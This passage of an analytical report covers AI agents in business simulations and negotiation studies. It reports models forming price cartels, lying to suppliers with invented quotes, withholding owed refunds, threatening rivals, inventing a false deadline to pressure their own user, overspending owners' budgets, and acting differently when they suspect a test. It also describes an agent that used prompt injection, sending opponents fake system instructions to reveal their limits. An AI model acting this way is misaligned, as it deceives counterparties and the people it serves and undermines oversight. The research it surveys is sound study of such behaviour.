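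Nine averages are too few to rule out a link, though, and the memory explanation reappeared a year later in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 earned less at its highest reasoning setting than at a lower one. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget more.

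### Scores since then

By late September 2026 the leading models worked steadily through the whole simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. BusinessDay reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten its competitors in February with $8,017, compared with $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Andon Labs attributes the top scores to steady work and cheap supplies, which an agent can get by haggling or finding a better wholesaler.

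Small gaps between models mean little. The margin of error on Opus 5's average is about $2,100, far more than its lead over Opus 4.7, which made $10,937. Newer models do not always earn more, either. Claude Opus 5.5 made only $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Subtracting model fees cuts Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to about $380, because a simulated year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. The research organisation Epoch AI also lists the scores in *Vending-Bench 2*, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard and has not run the test itself.

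### Rivals at the same location

In the Arena, each agent still has its own machine and its own score, but it can lose customers to the machine next door. Andon Labs notes that customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* describes a round from July 2026 in which the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because each went by a human name. They could also complain to the management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on them.

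Opus 4.6 drew press attention in February by organising a cartel. According to Inc., a business newsletter, it told one rival that it and "Owen Johnson", the alias of GPT-5.2, had agreed to charge $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3 for water, and asked the rival to charge similar prices. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that all three competitors joined. Opus 4.6 also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers, then denied having done so some months later in the simulation. When rivals ran desperately short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

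It also misled suppliers. It told one that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also been ordering from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. It supported other demands with invented supplier quotes. At the end of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successes because this had saved hundreds of dollars.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 avoided most of this behavior. Andon Labs ran it against Opus 4.7, which behaved much as Opus 4.6 had. Both agents received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 also told suppliers the truth about competing prices, and it still finished with more money than Opus 4.7. It did take part in price cartels, but in five later games it turned down every invitation to join one.

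Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and found none of the lying or attempts to control rivals that it had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one game it agreed to a pact, raised its main drinks prices by about 34% and noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened rivals with a price war if they left the pact. It ran its business much worse than Opus 4.7 did. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership" offer. Some of its good conduct towards suppliers may therefore have been due to weak bargaining.

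### Fable 5 and the problem of small samples

In June Andon Labs put another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, into five Arena games with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel in those games and finished last, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join cartels, while GPT-5.5 refused every invitation it received.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in a separate internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but its rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice that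 of Opus 4.8 after Andon Labs adjusted for volume.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that the model avoids misconduct an observer would easily detect but allows itself misconduct that is harder to spot. Another possible explanation is that its training material contains clearer condemnations of insurance fraud than of friendly emails about prices. The published runs don't show which explanation is correct.

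### The July round

The next round, in July, was between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol proposed the first pact, under which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost $1.50 to buy, and Sol argued that everyone would profit. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified, though Sol had broken the agreement first.

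Opus 5 was the worst offender overall. It proposed or joined cartels in all six games and broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Those counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each agent made. Opus 5 also tried to divide the market by product and set itself up as a wholesaler, offering rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted and threatening a price war if they refused. It never lied outright to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds that it owed.

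None of this won the game. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. Some press reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), say Opus 5 had the highest balance, $11,182, but that is its average from the single-player test, where it had no rivals.

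Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings could be right, because the Arena rewards deception with money and other tests may not.

### The September round

In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games between Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. This time none of the models fixed prices. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

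The three agents ended with about $26,600 in total, compared with about $17,600 for the three in July. The models were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that price-fixing lost anyone money, but there is no sign that the pacts, which kept collapsing, made anyone much money.

All three still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This matters because models often misremember prices. Some of Opus 5.5's false statements clearly met this standard. In one single-player run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and the supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied a list of real prices by about 0.79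 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote in its notes, as a standing policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from the supplier.

Dishonesty doesn't seem to be the price of success, though. GPT-6 Astra, the model at the top of the leaderboard, never lied.

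### Why price pacts hold or collapse

Economists have a standard account of when such a pact will hold, which may help explain Sol's behaviour in July, erratic as it looks. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day at $2.15. Each sells 30 at a profit of 65 cents a bottle and makes $19.50 a day. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 90 at a profit of 64 cents each and makes $57.60. Suppose its rivals cut their prices to cost the next day, and nobody makes any profit from then on.

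Whether cheating pays depends on how much the seller cares about tomorrow. Economists write this as a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. If the pact lasts indefinitely, keeping it is worth

19.50 + 19.50δ + 19.50δ² + … = 19.50 / (1 − δ).

Cheating earns 57.60 once. Keeping the pact is at least as good when 19.50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 57.60, or δ ≥ 0.66. The number of bottles cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the prices and the number of sellers. It would be 0.49 with two sellers and 0.90 with ten, because each seller earns less from the pact as more join, while the payoff from cheating stays the same.

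A seller with a daily discount factor of 0.66 would value a dollar due next week at about five cents. Any ordinary business is far more patient than that, so on these assumptions the pact should have held easily.

The assumption about punishment fails most clearly. Opus 5 matched Sol's price of $2.14 instead of cutting its own price to cost. If all three agents then share the market at that price, each makes $19.20 a day, only 30 cents less than under the pact. At that rate, Sol would take 127 days to lose the extra $38.10 it made on the first day, and the threshold for keeping the pact rises from 0.66 to about 0.99. Against rivals who respond so mildly, even a fairly patient seller should cheat. A cartel needs members willing to give up profit to punish a cheat, which may be why agents in several games threatened price wars.

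The Arena also ends on a fixed day, which every agent knows in advance. On day 365 the agents have no future profits to protect, so each does best to undercut the others, and competition drives the price down to cost. Keeping the pact on day 364 therefore can't secure cooperation on the last day, so each agent should undercut that day too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier day. If the agents all follow it and all expect the others to follow it, no pact can last even a day, however patient they are.

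People rarely reason this way. In experiments with a known last round, they often cooperate until shortly before the end. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that this can be rational if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is cooperative by nature. An Arena agent that doesn't know which model it faces has some reason to think there is such a chance.

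Real shops seldom know when their last day will be. For them, δ can also include the chance that there is a next period, and a shop that expects to be open next week has a reason to keep a profitable pact. For this reason, a cartel of agents would probably last longer in a real market than in the Arena. But cartels may form less often in real markets, because the Arena puts a few sellers side by side and gives each one the others' email addresses.

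### Collusion without messages

Prices can also rise when sellers never communicate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) studied simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and no instruction to cooperate. They tried different prices, observed the profits and gradually favoured whatever had worked. They ended up charging well above the competitive price.

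To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival responded with a cut of its own, and over the following rounds both returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then resume cooperating. A pact needs this behaviour, and the July agents mostly lacked it.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) greatly weakened the usual objection to this result, which was that it took hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice and no real market stays still for that long. In the paper's experiments, language models set prices without any prior practice in the market. For 300 rounds, each agent saw past prices and profits, left notes for itself and chose a new price. Agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

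The instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents charged more when told not to take actions that would undermine profitability than when reminded that a lower price usually sells more. Neither instruction mentioned collusion. The agents' notes suggested that fear of a price war helped to keep prices up. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without expecting it to affect how the agent treats competitors.

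Later experiments resembled the Arena more closely. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha, Cai and colleagues found that agents able to sell several products could divide the market by each specialising in one. Opus 5 tried to arrange the same thing by email. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo, Vazquez and colleagues found that sellers in a simulated auction colluded more when they could message one another. The amount of collusion varied by model and changed under pressure from an authority figure. Email thus seems to make collusion easier, but banning it wouldn't be enough to prevent high prices.

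### What competition law forbids

The law treats the two kinds of collusion differently, even when buyers pay the same price under both. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, whether or not it works. Real firms that made Sol's agreement would have broken the law as soon as they accepted the $2.15 floor, and breaking the agreement an instant later, as Sol did, would be no defence.

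Parallel pricing is lawful on its own. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may match each other's posted prices for years. To prove a conspiracy, a prosecutor needs further evidence of an agreement, such as messages or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement, but matching a competitor's price is not enough there either. One practical reason is that a court can order a firm to stop meeting with its rivals but cannot sensibly order it to ignore their prices.

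The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied would therefore probably escape liability, since they never agreed to anything. The Arena cartels would be much easier cases because the agents wrote down the price, the members and sometimes the threat. NeuronFeed, an AI news site, describes a case in between, in which Fable 5 told a rival in writing that it would not agree to fix prices but privately planned to match the rival's price. If Fable 5 decided this alone, its owner would probably not be liable, even if the refusal looks convenient. An investigator could at least read the agent's reasoning, a record that most human price-fixers don't leave.

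People who agree with competitors on prices can be liable even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015 the US Department of Justice prosecuted David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon and had written code to carry out a price agreement with his competitors. He pleaded guilty. A newer problem arises when an agent makes the agreement against its owner's wishes or without the owner's knowledge. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction or control, and hold the firm liable for what the algorithm does. American courts have long held companies responsible for price-fixing by employees who disobeyed instructions, but it is still unclear whether they will extend that rule to AI agents.

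Two shops that both run Claude may also arrive at the same price without any agreement, because their agents may reason alike. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful to use a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, but lawmakers had in mind services that collect competitors' data and recommend prices to all of them.

### Do the agents think the market is real?

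Many of the agents in these games had worked out that they were in a simulation. Manthorpe (2026) reported for Sky News, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Opus 4.6 was one of them. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that cheats suppliers it believes are simulated may be no danger to real ones.

Andon Labs accepts part of this objection. Its researchers acknowledged that the agents in the July round knew they were in a simulation, and that the results are closer to individual observations than to a firm ranking of models. Lukas Petersson replies that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has yet shown that current models do.

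His reply seems right but incomplete. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations is safe only if it can tell when a situation is real, and real commerce can look very contrived. In its real shops, Claudius met a run on tungsten cubes, forged board minutes and a fraudulent election. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that models have gone from a dreamy, confused state to a fairly good grasp of their situation. Even so, an agent that handled eight real orders a day and mistook one in fifty for part of a test would act about once a week as though nobody could get hurt.

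If an agent suspects it is being tested, its good conduct is also weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Opus 4.8 wondered whether another agent could report it, and skipped one pact because collusion was "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion on grounds of integrity. An agent that behaves well because it expects punishment may behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals may reflect better values, or the model may have recognized the test from the many articles about vending-machine cartels that were online by September.

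Luna's silence with job applicants and Mona's emails to regulators, both at real businesses, offer limited evidence that agents can deceive people outside a simulation, though neither case involved a cartel.

The instructions could explain much of how often the agents misbehaved. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer changed prices with far subtler wording than Andon Labs used, which told the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. That comes close to inviting misconduct, and few owners would tell an agent the same. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying at all, while other models in the same test lied freely.

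Andon Labs could test this by running the same games without that phrase, and again with a sentence that requires the agent to obey the law, and counting the cartels in each. It could also let the management act on complaints. Nobody in the July round paid a fine, so those games can't show how many of the pacts would have held if the agents had faced a real chance of punishment.

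## Project Deal: agents that bargain on both sides

The agents in the Vending-Bench Arena traded imaginary goods and had no real owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment. For a week in December 2025, employees in the company's San Francisco office bought and sold their own belongings through Claude agents that negotiated only with one another. Anthropic also gave some participants a weaker model than others, with the hidden purpose of measuring how much a better agent is worth and whether people notice when they have a worse one.

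### Four copies of one market

Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers and gave each a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agents' instructions. For example, one agent talked like a cowboy down on his luck because the employee it represented had asked for that.

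The agents traded on Slack. Software chose agents at random to take turns, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary English, with no fixed format for offers. Once trading began, humans could not intervene and agents could not consult their owners. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement for real use. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, explained a delay by claiming that it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human. The false claim did no harm, but a similar one about the condition of a bicycle might mislead a buyer.

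Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and the same goods. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only the deals in Run A were carried out. People met to hand over the goods, and Anthropic paid out each person's budget as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Participants did not know which run counted or how the runs differed until they had filled in a survey.

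In Run A the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

### What a better model was worth

Anthropic assigned models to people at random in Runs B and C, so it could compare how the same person did with each. People made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. To compare prices, Anthropic looked at items that sold in more than one run. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku was.

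The median item sold for $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is noticeable but small. It looks larger as a share of what each side stands to gain. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $6 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $18. The bargaining surplus, the gap between their reservation prices, is $12. If two Haiku agents agree on a price of $12, each person gains $6. From that starting point, Anthropic's estimates give the following results.

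| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $12.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $14.68 | $8.68 | $3.32 |
| Haiku | Opus | $9.55 | $3.55 | $8.45 |
| Opus | Opus | $12.23 | $6.23 | $5.77 |

A seller who upgrades alone raises the price by 22%, but their share of the surplus rises from half to 72%, and the buyer's gain falls by almost half. If both upgrade, the price moves by 23 cents, so both pay for a better agent and get almost the same deal as before. Even so, neither would want to keep Haiku while the other upgraded.

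There is little sign here that better agents found trades that weaker ones missed, which could still have made them worth having. The real run, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals. The four runs produced 782 altogether, so the three simulated runs averaged about 199. The two extra deals that Opus users made may have come largely at the expense of Haiku users.

These estimates are rough. Working back from the p-values Anthropic reports gives a plausible range of about 30 cents to $5 for the seller's advantage and about 50 cents to $4.40 for the buyer's. Anthropic also notes that the deals it observed were not a random sample. If Opus agents were better at finding promising trading partners, the estimates might overstate the effect.

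### What people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with their Opus deals, by about 0.2 points out of 7, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The survey also showed people what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rank the results. Twenty-eight participants had used Opus in one mixed run and Haiku, the weaker model, in the other. Seventeen of them preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. With so few people, this result is compatible with either no preference or a fairly strong preference for Opus. Unlike real customers, these participants could see how the same market had turned out with a different agent.

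The 11 may have been right. They were ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a bicycle they really wanted may reasonably not care about paying $2.45 too much for it. But a person who did care would find the loss hard to detect. Suppose the prices of comparable goods vary with a standard deviation of $10 for reasons unrelated to the agent. After n deals, the uncertainty in the average is 10/√n dollars. To distinguish a $2.50 disadvantage from bad luck, the owner needs that uncertainty to be at most $1.25, which takes at least (10 / 1.25)², or 64, deals. The average participant took part in about five deals in the real run. A persistent agent could reach 64 within months and would have records of them all, but its owner would also need to know what other people's agents had paid.

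### Instructions to bargain hard

Some volunteers asked their agents to be friendly, and others wanted them to haggle. One told his agent to negotiate hard and open with a very low offer. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then checked whether those people did better.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers. Neither difference was statistically significant, and neither was the effect of aggressiveness on whether an item sold. Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions.

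That conclusion is too strong for the data. The p-value for aggressive buyers is 0.778, which implies that the true effect could be anything from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. A $3.30 saving would exceed the benefit of having an Opus buyer. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions and kept them in every run, so the test of instructions compares different people, and there were only 69.

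The correction for asking prices is debatable too, because naming a high price is one of the main ways to bargain hard and may be part of how Opus did so well. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku opened at $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35.

### Agents that overspend

Project Deal compared two models from one company, while *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from three developers, ranging from the old GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The agents bargained over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The seller knew the item's wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer knew only the retail price and its own budget, which the researchers set at five levels,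 from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. This design yields about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

The researchers measured the cost of having a weaker agent by comparing 39 deals that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than R1 did in the same position, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. Houses dominate the averages, so 2% came to about $30,000 per purchase. Sellers lose a larger share of their profit than of the price, because their costs don't fall when the price does. If goods cost the seller 80% of the normal price, a 14% cut removes about 70% of the profit.

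In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the two mattered about equally. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues told only the sellers what the goods had cost. People selling used goods in Project Deal had no comparable advantage.

Some agents also exceeded their owners' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but went over budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and weaker model.

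No agent exceeded its budget when that budget was at or above the retail price, but agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. Across budget levels, the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Some agents paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer disclosed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on that figure.

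Telling an agent its spending limit can therefore cost the buyer money. If a workshop owner tells her agent that it may pay up to $1,200 for a load of oak, it may treat $1,199 as a success. She would do better to give the agent a lower target and let the payment system enforce the real limit.

She could also insist on approving each deal, which would have prevented the $900 phone and the second snowboard. But this safeguard depends on the agent consulting her honestly. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies agents that consult their users while negotiating over firewood, food and water. In one example, the agent pressed its user to accept a tentative deal by inventing a two-minute time limit and threatening to finalise the deal itself unless the user objected in time. A single example can't show how common this is, but an owner's approval gives her very little protection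 if the agent gets it with a false deadline.

### Which bargaining styles win

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the largest experiment on bargaining between agents. In an online competition, 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, so only the instructions differed. The researchers told the model to pretend that it knew nothing about negotiation and to take its whole strategy from the participant's text.

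In the first round, agents haggled over a used table. Participants saw their results, revised their instructions and entered a second round with three tasks: negotiating the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In the two contract tasks, the sides cared about different terms, so each could gain by conceding the terms it cared about less. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles. The 197 agents in the second round therefore produced 38,612 negotiations for each task, and the whole competition produced about 180,000. The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, how many messages they needed, and how the other agent rated the experience.

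Warm agents, whose instructions emphasised friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs, did better on all the main measures. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated the warmth of every set of instructions, and its ratings agreed fairly well with one researcher's ratings of a sample. Dominant agents, whose instructions stressed firmness and their own interests, were especially good at claiming value. An agent could be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives the example of "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal, and which did well at both.

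An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had orders to be ruthless and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, which lowered its average result because a failed negotiation earned nothing beyond what the agent could have got elsewhere. In the chair task, agents closed between 40% and 86% of their negotiations. An agent that closes 40% has to gain 2.15 times as much from each deal to match the average result of one that closes 86%.

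In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one party has very poor alternatives, because that party may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways too. And GPT-4o-mini, like most chatbots, was trained to be agreeable, so a model trained to bargain may not respond to friendliness in the same way.

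Project Deal found no clear effect of instructions, while the competition found large effects, but the two results are compatible. The competition's participants had days to refine their instructions, tested them in practice negotiations, and faced rivals using the same model, whereas Anthropic's volunteers mentioned a preference in a ten-minute chat. Each agent in the competition also took part in nearly 400 negotiations per task, enough to detect effects that Project Deal would have missed.

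One of the best agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their best and final one, with a promise that the sender would not see the answer. If an opponent later proposed something worse than what it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question taken from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Opponents rated the experience very poorly, which kept the agent from winning overall. The winner, "NegoMate", followed instructions to work out its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation and to keep that reasoning hidden. A trick like Inject+Voss's helps an agent in a single-price deal, and the bad rating hurts the agent only if ratings are counted, as they were in the competition.

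### Results from newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are now old. Later work with newer models supports the finding that agents differ, but casts doubt on the idea that a bigger or more recent model always bargains better.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and negotiate with suppliers. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81% of the available bargaining range, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, kept 60%. On a $12 range, that gap is worth $2.58 per purchase, close to the difference between Opus and Haiku in Project Deal. The match is partly luck, since these suppliers followed a few fixed behaviour patterns, but it suggests that the gap between agents remains. Almost every completed negotiation with an honest supplier ended in a deal, so the models differed mainly in the prices they got.

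Some of the difference comes from simple habits. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 opened at about three times its cost as a seller, while other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made concessions to close the deal, and it won a high share of the surplus while reaching agreement often. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, settled early as a buyer and captured less of the surplus. Both habits resemble what happened to the ruby, although two items in an office market are weak evidence on their own.

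Other researchers have found that generally more capable models are not reliably better at bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that better models did not negotiate better. The humans adapted to their opponents, while the models tended to fix on extreme positions whatever their bargaining power. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that larger models did better within Google's Gemini family but not consistently across developers. Zhu and colleagues had also found a clear effect of size within the Qwen2.5 family. Size seems to help when models are otherwise similar, but differences in training can outweigh it.

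Training for the task can make a large difference. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, trained to bargain as a buyer. Against a stubborn simulated seller, it closed 40% of deals, compared with under 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. It also captured nearly four times as much of the surplus. The deal rate alone would be weak evidence of skill, because walking away from a stubborn seller is sometimes right. The developers tested the model in the setting they had trained it for, which favours it.

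If specialist training matters this much, paying for the most capable general model may not protect a consumer. Unlike a household, a large retailer can train a negotiator on thousands of its own deals. But cheap specialist agents could narrow the gap if someone made them available to the public.

Deals with several terms remain difficult for agents. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a car negotiation in which the buyer offered to change the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by adding accessories and demanding that the allowance return to $5,000. Each move made sense on its own, but the agents were not working towards any combination of terms. Project Deal mostly avoided this difficulty because its agents usually had only a price to settle.

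### Walmart's negotiating software

Walmart has used automated negotiation with real suppliers for several years. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) explains that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with them all would have cost more than it saved. Walmart turned to Pactum, a start-up whose co-founder Martin Rand had studied negotiation at Harvard Business School, according to Fortune (2021).

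The chatbot Walmart uses differs a great deal from the agents in Project Deal. Walmart's buyers first choose the suppliers and decide which trades are acceptable, such as a lower price in return for faster payment, so the chatbot can't decide on its own to give an item away. It offers these options to a person at the supplier, who can accept one or make a counteroffer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes the results as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same offers.

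In the pilot, Walmart's international division invited about 100 small suppliers, and 89 agreed to take part. The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got more time to pay. Later claims of savings are higher. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats Pactum's figure of 3%, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports an average of 7% to 10% after Walmart extended the system to more countries and larger suppliers.

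All of these numbers come from companies with an interest in the result. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the account of the pilot, is Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing. The comparison also favors the software, because many of these suppliers had never negotiated with Walmart before. The savings therefore don't show that the chatbot bargains as well as a human buyer, and may show mainly that some negotiation is better than none.

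The same caution applies to reports that suppliers like the chatbot, because they don't measure whether the supplier or Walmart gained more from the deal. Fox Business reports that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human, and in a survey cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Those figures are easy to believe for small firms whose alternative was a standard form.

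Some outside evidence covers relations with suppliers. *Brave new procurement deals* (2025), an academic experiment, tested chatbots that negotiated for the buyer in either a collaborative or a competitive style. Suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again. Those facing the competitive one tended to match its insistent and intimidating language. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case from Thunderbird School of Global Management, reports savings from the software at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, but also difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

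According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart's software now agrees on terms for restocking cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At Maersk, an expert still approves the final agreement.

### Reputation, repeat dealing and hostile counterparties

The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods. One told Claude that he wanted his co-workers to see him as nice, not as a haggler. Someone who sold a colleague a faulty bike would have had to face them in the office the next day. Agents acting for strangers have no such restraint unless the market provides one. The experiment lasted only a week, which was too short to show whether a good or bad record would affect later deals. Vaccaro and colleagues couldn't test this in the MIT competition either, because they studied only single encounters. They suggest that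 the benefits of warmth might grow as trust builds, or that the best strategy might be to switch between warmth and dominance.

The limited evidence on repeat dealing suggests that the side with the better memory benefits. Maersk's software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 16 of the 18 models did worse on repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier than if the prices they obtained had come in random order. They apparently did not learn from earlier deals, though they had the chance. If the workshop's agent has this weakness and the sawmill's software resembles Maersk's, the workshop will pay a little more for its oak each time.

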